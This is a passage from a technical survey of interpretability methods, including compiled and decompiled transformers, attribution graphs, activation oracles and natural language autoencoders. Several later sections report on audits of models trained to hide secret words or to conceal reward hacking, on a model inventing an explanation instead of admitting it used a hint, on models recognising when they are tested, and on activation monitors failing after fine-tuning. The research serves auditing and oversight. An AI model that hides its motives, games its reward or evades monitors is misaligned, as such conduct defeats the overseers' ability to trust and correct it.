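*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights without training. The compiler finds which values each variable can take, translates each operation into an attention head or MLP block from a library of hand-designed parts, and arranges these in layers. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable. A program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" needs only one working head, one working MLP block and a 14-dimensional residual stream.

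Researchers know exactly what a compiled model does, so they can check whether an interpretability tool finds it. But *Tracr* models are much tidier than trained ones, with no layer normalization (a rescaling step in most transformers) and no superposition unless someone compresses them afterwards. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) tried to recover RASP programs from compiled models, but a method that works on these may fail on trained models.

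### Transformers trained to become programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers under constraints that guarantee they can be translated into Python. The residual stream consists of separate named variables. In the basic design, each head compares one variable at the current position with one variable at other positions, using a learned table of matching values, and copies a third variable from the closest match. Each MLP block works as a lookup table. The model can mix several options during training, but a gradually falling "temperature" moves it towards using only one. A program then converts the trained model into code.

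The method exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven small tasks, such as reversing or sorting up to eight symbols. It also did better than a standard transformer at recognising names in news articles, with an F1 of 76.1 against 70.5. But on the hardest versions of the small tasks, with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, it fell more than 50 percentage points behind the standard transformer. The code could also be hard to follow. One sorting program ran to about 300 lines, not counting the weights of the final classifier, and relied on heuristics such as making 1 a more likely answer near the start if the input contains a 1.

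*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) shows what readable code can add to a test score. One of its programs counts how often each symbol occurs. It made no mistakes on its test set, but when given seven copies of the symbol 4, it output six. The code had counted to seven correctly, but the classifier that chooses the answer had no label for seven, because seven was never a correct answer in the training examples. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the model five times. All five versions were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven symbols from an alphabet of six, a more complete test than most explanations of a network get.

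Other errors were harder to trace. Another program had to list the symbols in [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4] from most to least frequent, but it output [4, 4, 1] instead of [4, 3, 1]. It correctly counted four 4s, but the final classifier multiplies that count by learned weights. At the second position, this lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so the program chose 4 again. The program's steps are readable, but the error comes from a table of learned weights.

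Lee and colleagues also found that the usual measure, the share of output tokens that are correct, made some programs look far better than they were. The selected addition program got 75% of tokens right but only 3% of complete answers. Accuracy can also drop sharply when a partly trained model that still mixes options is forced to pick one. One addition model got 90.5% of complete answers right while it could still mix options, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right.

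### Python programs for attention heads

These methods require an unusual model. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, instead had a language model write programs for the heads of ordinary pretrained transformers. For each head, they went through these steps:

1. Record the head's attention patterns on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.
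2. Summarise the patterns in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, which lists strongly connected pairs of tokens and their weights.
3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 for a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts the whole attention pattern. The function can use standard language tools, for example to find a word's grammatical role.
4. Score the prediction by IoU, show Claude the sentences with the best and worst scores, and ask for one revision.
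5. Keep whichever version does better on sentences that Claude has not seen.

Attention weights are fractions, so IoU here is the sum of the smaller of each pair of values divided by the sum of the larger:

IoU = Σ min(a, p) / Σ max(a, p),

where a is the true weight and p is the predicted one. Suppose a token gives the first three tokens attention of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the program predicts (1, 0, 0). The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the IoU is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. Each row of an attention pattern adds up to 1, so if a program puts a share m of the attention in the right place, its IoU is m/(2 − m). An IoU of 0.54 therefore means that 70% of the attention is in the right place, and an IoU of 0.79 means about 88%.

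The library of 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150, or nine cents per head. Hayes and colleagues then tried other heads' programs on each head and kept the best one for each. The third column below shows the main results. The last two columns come from an appendix, which also gives lower averages for the best programs (0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama) without explaining the difference.

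| Model | Heads | Mean IoU of best program | Mean IoU of the head's own program | Heads whose best program was written for another head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 99.9% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.79 | not tested | not tested |

The programs were a much worse fit for BERT, the fourth model. Its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which makes their patterns harder to predict.

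Claude studied examples of each head's behaviour and wrote a program for it, but the last column shows that a program written for some other head almost always fitted better. Most of the success therefore comes from searching a library of programs, much as Bau and colleagues searched a list of concepts for the best match to each image unit, except that a language model wrote this library.

The library also contains many similar programs. In GPT-2, a large share of heads match programs that attend mainly to the first token, and a few recurring programs dominate in Llama-3B. Heads often attend to the first token when they have little to add to the model's computation, because their attention weights must sum to one. Researchers call this an attention sink.

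A sink makes a high IoU easy to get. Suppose a head gives 85% of its attention to the first token and the other 15% to the subject of the sentence. A program that always predicts the first token has an IoU of 0.85/1.15, or 0.74, which equals TinyLlama's average. Yet it misses the attention to the subject, which is the only informative thing the head does. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with uniform attention, a random token for each row and a random token for the whole sentence. The programs easily beat all three, but always predicting the first token would have been a much harder baseline to beat.

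### What happens when programs replace heads?

Hayes and colleagues also replaced the heads' attention patterns with the programs while the model ran, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. When they used programs from the wrong category, it rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

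The wrong programs are a weak comparison, because they actively feed misplaced information into the model. Deleting the heads is a fairer one:

- In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, substituting programs did less damage to perplexity than deletion at every level tested.
- In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were gone.
- On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the results for programs and deletion were nearly the same until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone.

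Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks, which a model hardly needs. They still conclude that their method almost completely captures the role of up to 30–40% of heads, because replacing that many did not significantly harm benchmark scores. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-2, where deleting the same heads did about as little harm. The benchmarks are also insensitive, since each score is based on 200 questions and has a standard error of about three percentage points.

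The better evidence is perplexity in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, and the heads replaced later in TinyLlama, where programs preserved something that deletion destroyed. A more informative score would adapt OpenAI's intervention test for neuron labels and measure what share of the damage from deletion a program avoids. If deleting a head raises perplexity by 2% and replacing it with its program raises perplexity by 1.9%, the program scores 0.05, however high its IoU. Because deleting some heads changes almost nothing, those heads would have no meaningful score.

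Even a program that perfectly predicted where a head attends would explain only part of what the head does. The model's learned weights would still determine what information the head takes from those positions and how that information affects later layers.

### Recovering the program of a whole model

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate a complete transformer into a program without using a language model to write the code. They first rewrite it as an equivalent program in their own version of RASP, then remove as much of the program as they can.

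The translation depends on splitting sums. At the first layer, the vector at each position is a token vector plus a position vector. A head computes an attention score by multiplying the vectors at two positions, so the score splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each part becomes a `select` line with a table of numbers. A person can read this table, unlike the original weights, because its rows and columns are tokens or positions. Later layers split the same way, with a separate variable for every path that information can take.

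Layer normalization makes it harder to write a model as a program, because it divides each vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the parts of the vector together. The contributions of the parts can then no longer be separated. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that they can replace the standard deviation with a constant without noticeably changing what the model does. They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, the program gives the same outputs as the model.

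The program also gets very long as layers are added. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers. The number of `select` lines grows with the square of the number of variables. A one-layer model for finding the most frequent character in a string becomes a program of 56 lines, while a four-layer model for the same task becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

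To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach a trainable switch to each connection. The training objective favours turning connections off and penalises changes to the model's output. Pruning starts with whole heads and MLP blocks and then moves on to individual paths, so nobody has to write out all 16 million lines. A later step replaces tables of numbers with simple operations from a library, such as "key equals query", wherever this preserves the output. This worked for about a third of the `select` lines but only 19% of the MLP operations, so people still had to interpret many tables by eye.

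Both programs for the most frequent character shrank to three lines. The first line averages the token vectors, which gives the share of each character, the second turns these shares into scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. Other programs were less obvious:

- **Sorting.** At each step, the model attends to numbers larger than the last one it wrote, and most of all to the smallest of these. An MLP operation then picks the strongest. When no larger number remains, attention spreads out evenly, and the same operation ends the list.
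- **Copying a string with no repeated tokens.** One line records which token comes before each position. The next finds the position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token there. This is the procedure of an induction head, which the method recovered without being told to look for one.
- **Checking brackets nested up to four deep.** Averaging gives the model only the proportions of opening and closing brackets, not their numbers. It gets around this by using the start marker, which occurs exactly once, as a unit of measurement. After the marker, three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the proportions are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The surplus of opening brackets is 2/5, or twice the marker's share, so two brackets are still open.

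These programs apply to inputs of any length the model can take, whereas the hand-derived circuit for indirect objects specifies which heads matter for a few sentence templates.

### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models, with one to four layers, on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They counted decompilation as successful if the program and the model gave the same answer on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a successful program can still differ from the model on up to one input in ten.

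They expected success to depend on whether a model could handle inputs longer than those it had trained on. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) had used a restricted version of RASP to study this ability, and later theory linked it to tasks that have short RASP programs. The results mostly fit:

| Type of task | Tasks where a model handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Other tasks | Decompiled |
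|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three failed algorithmic tasks were addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. For each task, the table covers the model that handled long inputs best. When Huang and colleagues trained ten new models for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, they could decompile 56 of the 80. All ten models for finding the most frequent character gave the same program, but they could decompile only one of the ten for counting from one number to another.

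Huang and colleagues interpret these failures as evidence about the models, since a model that relies on messy heuristics has no short program to recover. This is plausible for models that break down on longer inputs. It is less convincing for the five formal languages where models were 100% accurate at up to three times the training length but still could not be decompiled. These models needed their original layer normalization. One of the five languages was brackets nested up to three deep, although the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. The models for these five languages may well follow simple algorithms that the method cannot express, a possibility Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

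They have not applied the method to large language models, and they doubt that a simple program could describe an entire one. A language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are the best evidence for this, because many language models have them and they work like the program for copying.

### Circuits in large models

Researchers usually describe the circuits of larger models as networks of dictionary features instead. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the standard method, the attribution graph, and applied it to an 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replace the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

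This replacement is only a rough copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns at their original values for each prompt they study. The copy then matches the original exactly on that prompt, though it may reach the answer by a different mechanism. Every feature becomes a node in a graph, and the strength of each connection is the earlier feature's activation times a weight that is fixed for that prompt. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

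The researchers did the rest by hand. They labelled the features, sometimes starting from automatic labels but generally trusting their own more, and grouped features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but the researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. They might have separated them for another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

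A labelled graph makes less precise predictions than a program. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 as the last digits. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but not what the new digit would be.

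### Automating the labels

Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, and several groups have since tried to automate the work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) names features by fixed rules, so a feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" is named "Texas". It then groups features that have the same name and role. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features that have similar causes and effects in the graph, much as CircuitLens groups passages.

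Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, found that a simpler method works fairly well. GPT-5 mini describes each feature and then sorts the descriptions into groups, for about $0.05 to $0.60 per graph. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, a language model used each group's description to pick out a member of the group from ten features. It was right 81% of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups, when these were similar in size to the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. It did equally well with both when asked to recognise text that activates a group.

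These scores measure whether a group has a clear common theme, which isn't always what the analysis needs. Features that share only a first letter might score badly as a group even if grouping them is the best way to explain an acronym. A more relevant test used 100 questions about capitals, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the model has to work out the state or country first. The automatic annotation found a group for this step in 97 cases. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Patel and colleagues note that their method ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections to other features.

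The largest gap in these graphs is attention, and better labels would not fill it. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph shows what information moves between positions but not why a head attended to a particular position. In the acronym example, the word "National" seems to have little influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns. The Python programs for heads, by contrast, predict where a head attends but not what information it moves.

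## Can a model be trained to describe activations in words?

A verbalizer takes an activation as input, whereas an explainer model gets only example text. It also isn't limited to one property chosen beforehand, as a linear probe is. Everything inside a verbalizer is learned and only its output is symbolic, so what it writes depends heavily on what its training rewards. Researchers have tried three main training signals: correct answers to questions, correct predictions of text, and accurate reconstruction of the activation.

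### Questions with known answers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of another copy of the same model. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, they add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

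h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle's remaining layers then process v together with the question. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds:

- **System prompts.** Hidden instructions tell the model under study to adopt a persona or obey a constraint, and the oracle answers questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- **Classification.** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions based on seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive.
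- **Context.** The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it receives. Any text can supply such examples, so this task needs no labels.

An oracle could do well on these tasks by recovering the input text and answering from that. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles on models that had been fine-tuned on information missing from their prompts. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models had learned biographies of fictional people and received only a person's name. When oracles for open models were asked about details such as the person's favourite food, they were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles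 can evidently recover information that is not in the text, but they were usually wrong on these tests.

### Wrong answers and blind spots

An oracle's wrong answers look just like its right ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a confidence score that would tell them apart. A score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They tested four oracles on secret words, which the oracles got right 17% to 65% of the time.

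Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle gave 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times and using the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. This was the best-calibrated method for free-text answers. When the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better, and in one case more than doubled its accuracy.

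An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list. Checking whether samples agree also can't reveal an error that the oracle makes consistently. A score that is well calibrated for secret words may not be well calibrated for questions about motives.

An oracle's success can also depend on which layer the activations come from. One of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles found the secret word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the model, but 41% of the time from activations three quarters of the way through. An auditor who finds nothing may therefore only have chosen the wrong layer. Torrielli and colleagues also cite tests by Jakkli and colleagues (2026) on safety tasks, in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

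Results also depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that just rewording a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. A question can also cue a made-up answer. When they asked an oracle about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They also raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor implanted in a model during training.

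### Answers that depend on sixteen concepts

It is hard to tell which part of an activation led to an oracle's answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting a feature dictionary between the activation and the decoder, the language model that answers. For each token, an encoder scores 32,768 concepts and keeps the 16 strongest, as a top-k sparse autoencoder does. The decoder receives only these concepts and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to choose concepts that are useful for answering many different questions.

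Training has two stages. Huang and colleagues first cut web text into pieces of 48 tokens and ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the first 32. The encoder read the activations on the second 16 tokens, and the decoder had to predict the last 16. They trained both parts to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, concepts),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens to be predicted. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model had assumed about its user. Although the aim is to predict the model's behaviour, the first stage predicts the text that really came next. Huang and colleagues also tried predicting the model's own output probabilities, but the results were slightly worse.

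The decoder sometimes revealed things that the model did not report. In one test, a prompt gave Llama the answer to a question about a large prime number and called it a top-secret shortcut. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation, while the decoder often mentioned the hint. In another test, a prompt disguised a request for dangerous instructions as a dream. The decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method.

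Limiting the decoder to 16 concepts can reduce its performance. It did best on the prime numbers when Huang and colleagues removed the limit and gave it the full activations. Removing the limit also more than tripled its success on one of the other disguised requests. The concepts became little easier to interpret after about 100 million training tokens, and ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active features overtook them in interpretability.

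The benefit is that a person can inspect the concepts behind an answer. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, and it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts and responsibility. But the label also included full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have little to do with liability. Running the decoder on harmless requests would show whether the concept is specific to refusals.

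A second example has better support. When Llama wrongly judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues had already shown that date-related neurons help cause this error, since suppressing them corrects it.

### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't require questions with known answers. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns these into an estimate ĥ. Training minimises

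loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

after scaling every activation to length 1. To measure progress, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which favours descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions. Nothing in the loss requires readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on pairs of activations and summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 writes each summary by reading a piece of text and describing what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3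 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for departing from the initial style helps keep the text readable.

Editing the text shows that it has some causal connection to the model's behaviour. In the rhyme experiment, steering with the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time, but replacing the activation with one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6.

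Another edit is more informative because it did not mention the output. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model to match. This produced odd answers more often than steering in a random direction did. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

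A verbalizer's main advantage for auditors is that it can suggest explanations they hadn't considered. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's text referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

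In a more systematic test, an AI agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data found the hidden motive only 12% to 15% of the time with a verbalizer, and less than 3% with other tools. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, which had learned about these flaws from a fictional research paper, so some of what it wrote may have come from the verbalizer's own weights and not from the activations. That would still help an auditor, but it would not be evidence of what the audited model was representing at the time.

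### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

Verbalizers often confabulate, adding details that are fluent and relevant but false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general subject of a text were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. They therefore recommend reading the output for themes and checking any conclusion by another method.

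They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek and colleagues retrained verbalizers for three open models and found that the rate rose. An index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects correlated with the FVE at 0.78 to 0.96.

Šekrst and Geld explain why better reconstruction need not make the text more truthful. Suppose the text describes an activation as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model as deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If the second part were replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is guessing the reader's wealth or education, the score would drop only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. Text can therefore score well by identifying the activation, even if it describes the activation's role wrongly.

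The rabbit experiment seems to be a counterexample, because changing the description changed the behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new words merely pointed to a different region of activation space. The intervention, not the reconstruction score, showed what this region does. They are right about the score, but we can't tell from their argument how often descriptions are false.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims by changing 1,517 specific claims from a released verbalizer, one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%.

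In October 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compared true and false descriptions more directly. A second model wrote altered versions of explanations from a released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B, each with one false claim, such as that a user was asking about copyright instead of trademarks. The reconstructor then turned each version into an activation.

| Change to the explanation | Average increase in reconstruction error |
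|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Replaced by another activation's explanation | 23.86° |

A false claim in nearly the same words worsened the reconstruction much less than a faithful paraphrase did. The effect is small because the reconstruction is already about 22 degrees from the true activation, and changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. The error therefore grows only to about √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees.

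The original explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat explanations with one false claim only 60.2% of the time (chance is 50%). The second result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%.

The experiment also assumes that the original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of claims by a released verbalizer for the same model were unsupported or contradicted by the text, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the success rate towards chance. It would not change the geometry, so reconstruction would still barely reward the verbalizer for getting a single detail right.

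The experiment covered only one released model and claims that could be checked against the conversation. Auditors care more about claims that can't be checked this way. For instance, Anthropic reports that verbalizer text suggested Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Making other test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the text reflects a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that the rate would also fall if the activation represented only how artificial a prompt looks.

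### Changing the reward, the input or the model

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues proposed a different reward, which they call Flow-NLA. The usual reward depends on the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two directions, but left and right average to zero, so the best guess is still zero and the verbalizer earns no extra reward. Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, "horizontal" lets the reconstructor conclude that the activation points right, and the verbalizer is rewarded for the description.

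The table compares this with the usual reward. Classification accuracy measures how well another model can answer questions about the source text from the explanation alone.

| Model | False or unsupported claims, usual reward | Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, usual reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
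| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced confabulation without making the explanations less useful for classification, but most claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't check claims against the text either, so it could still favour false ones.

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing directly rewarded a verbalizer for making true claims. During the last 50 training steps, a language model rewarded claims that the text supported and penalised those it contradicted. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer's claims became vague and hedged. They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, since a single activation can lack information that is elsewhere in the network.

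These changes improved most of the test scores. Some tests measured information that Qwen3-8B has but does not report well, such as the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the verbalizer's text than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the essay alone, so a verbalizer may help a stronger model less.

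The changes did not help with a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing checked this by removing the hint and seeing whether Qwen's answer changed. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. They cite another study by Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in which verbalizers and other activation-based tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

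Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead. His method, RECAP, trains linear probes together with the model so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. In Pythia-160M, a separate probe could then rank a verbalizer's true claims about those facts above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. But developers would have to choose the facts before or during training, which removes much of the reason to use an open-ended verbalizer.

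### Should researchers train interpreters end to end?

Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on Predictive Concept Decoders, argues that researchers should train interpreters directly on tasks that require understanding the network. He draws on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. A network may contain far more structure than people can catalogue, and an interpreter has to learn that structure to predict well how the network will behave or respond to interventions. Developers can check these predictions automatically, so they can keep adding data and computation. A short list of concepts, or a reward for making claims that people can test, then makes some of the interpreter's knowledge available to people. On this view, sparse features are valuable because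 people can inspect them, whether or not they are the network's true units.

There is some evidence that more training helps. Predictive Concept Decoders generally improved with more training data, and in Karvonen and colleagues' study, the full mixture of training tasks gave the best results for ten of twelve combinations of model and test. But more training helps only if the objective rewards what people want to know. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, after the first 100 steps, verbalizers got worse at revealing a book's historical period and the methods behind mathematical answers, even though reconstruction kept improving.

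Barez argues for explicit hypotheses and tests in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford. Suppose part of a medical model becomes active for a patient aged 72. It might detect age, risk factors or numbers above 50. If older patients usually have more risk factors, these descriptions make similar predictions on ordinary data, so training an interpreter on more of that data might never separate them. The difference matters for repairs, because removing an age detector might fix a bias, while removing a risk detector would make the model worse. Barez's proposed system would list the possible descriptions and test them on cases where their predictions differ, such as a young patient with many risk factors. It would then intervene on the model to check whether it changes as predicted. He also objects that a flat list of 16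 concepts leaves out how they combine.

The two positions overlap. Barez calls the learned methods complementary and would use one to read activations within his own system. Steinhardt's proposed tasks include predicting the effects of interventions, which would reward an interpreter for distinguishing age from risk. None of the three designs was trained on that task, so the strongest version of his proposal is largely untested. Barez's agenda is also still a proposal, with no results.

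One of Barez's examples shows how easily the problem with reconstruction could return. A doctor asks that hair colour not influence a model's decisions about surgery. The system changes the model's weights until a trained reader outputs "No" when asked whether hair colour matters, then uses the same reader to confirm the repair. The training could change what the reader detects without changing how the model decides. A safer test would be to change the hair colour in a patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes.

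## What happens to an explanation when the model changes?

Training fits a probe, a dictionary or a verbalizer to one version of a model, but developers often compress the models they deploy, fine-tune them for new tasks or replace them with successors. Anyone relying on the explanation then has to decide whether to keep it, repair it or start again. A hand-written rule has no weights that can go out of date, but the unit it describes may behave differently in the changed model.

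### Why a probe depends on one model's coordinates

A probe's score, w·x + b, depends only on the part of the activation x that lies along w. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and harmful prompts average (1, 0) and harmless ones (−1, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 separates them. An update then rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so the averages become (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the next layer's weights rotate the same way, the model's output doesn't change. But the frozen probe now gives both groups an average score of 0, and its AUC falls to about 0.5. A new probe with w = (0, 1) would work as well as the old one did.

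If the update instead shifts every activation by (3, 0), every score rises by 3. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a monitor that raises an alarm when the score is above zero now flags nearly everything.

Models trained separately have unrelated coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models' residual streams have the same width and depth. An updated model starts from its predecessor's coordinates, so whether an explanation still applies depends on how far the update moves them.

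### Compression does little harm, but fine-tuning often does

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and tested them after several kinds of update:

- Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits.
- LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Developers can keep the correction separate or merge it into the weights.
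- QLoRA trains such a correction on top of a quantized model.

The probes read the last token of the prompt. Each of the 2,520 test cases combined a model, a concept, an update, one of six layers and one of five random samples of the probe's training data.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
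| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, which mostly preserves the activations too. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. Separate and merged corrections damaged almost exactly the same probes, so the cause is the change in the weights, not how the developer serves the model.

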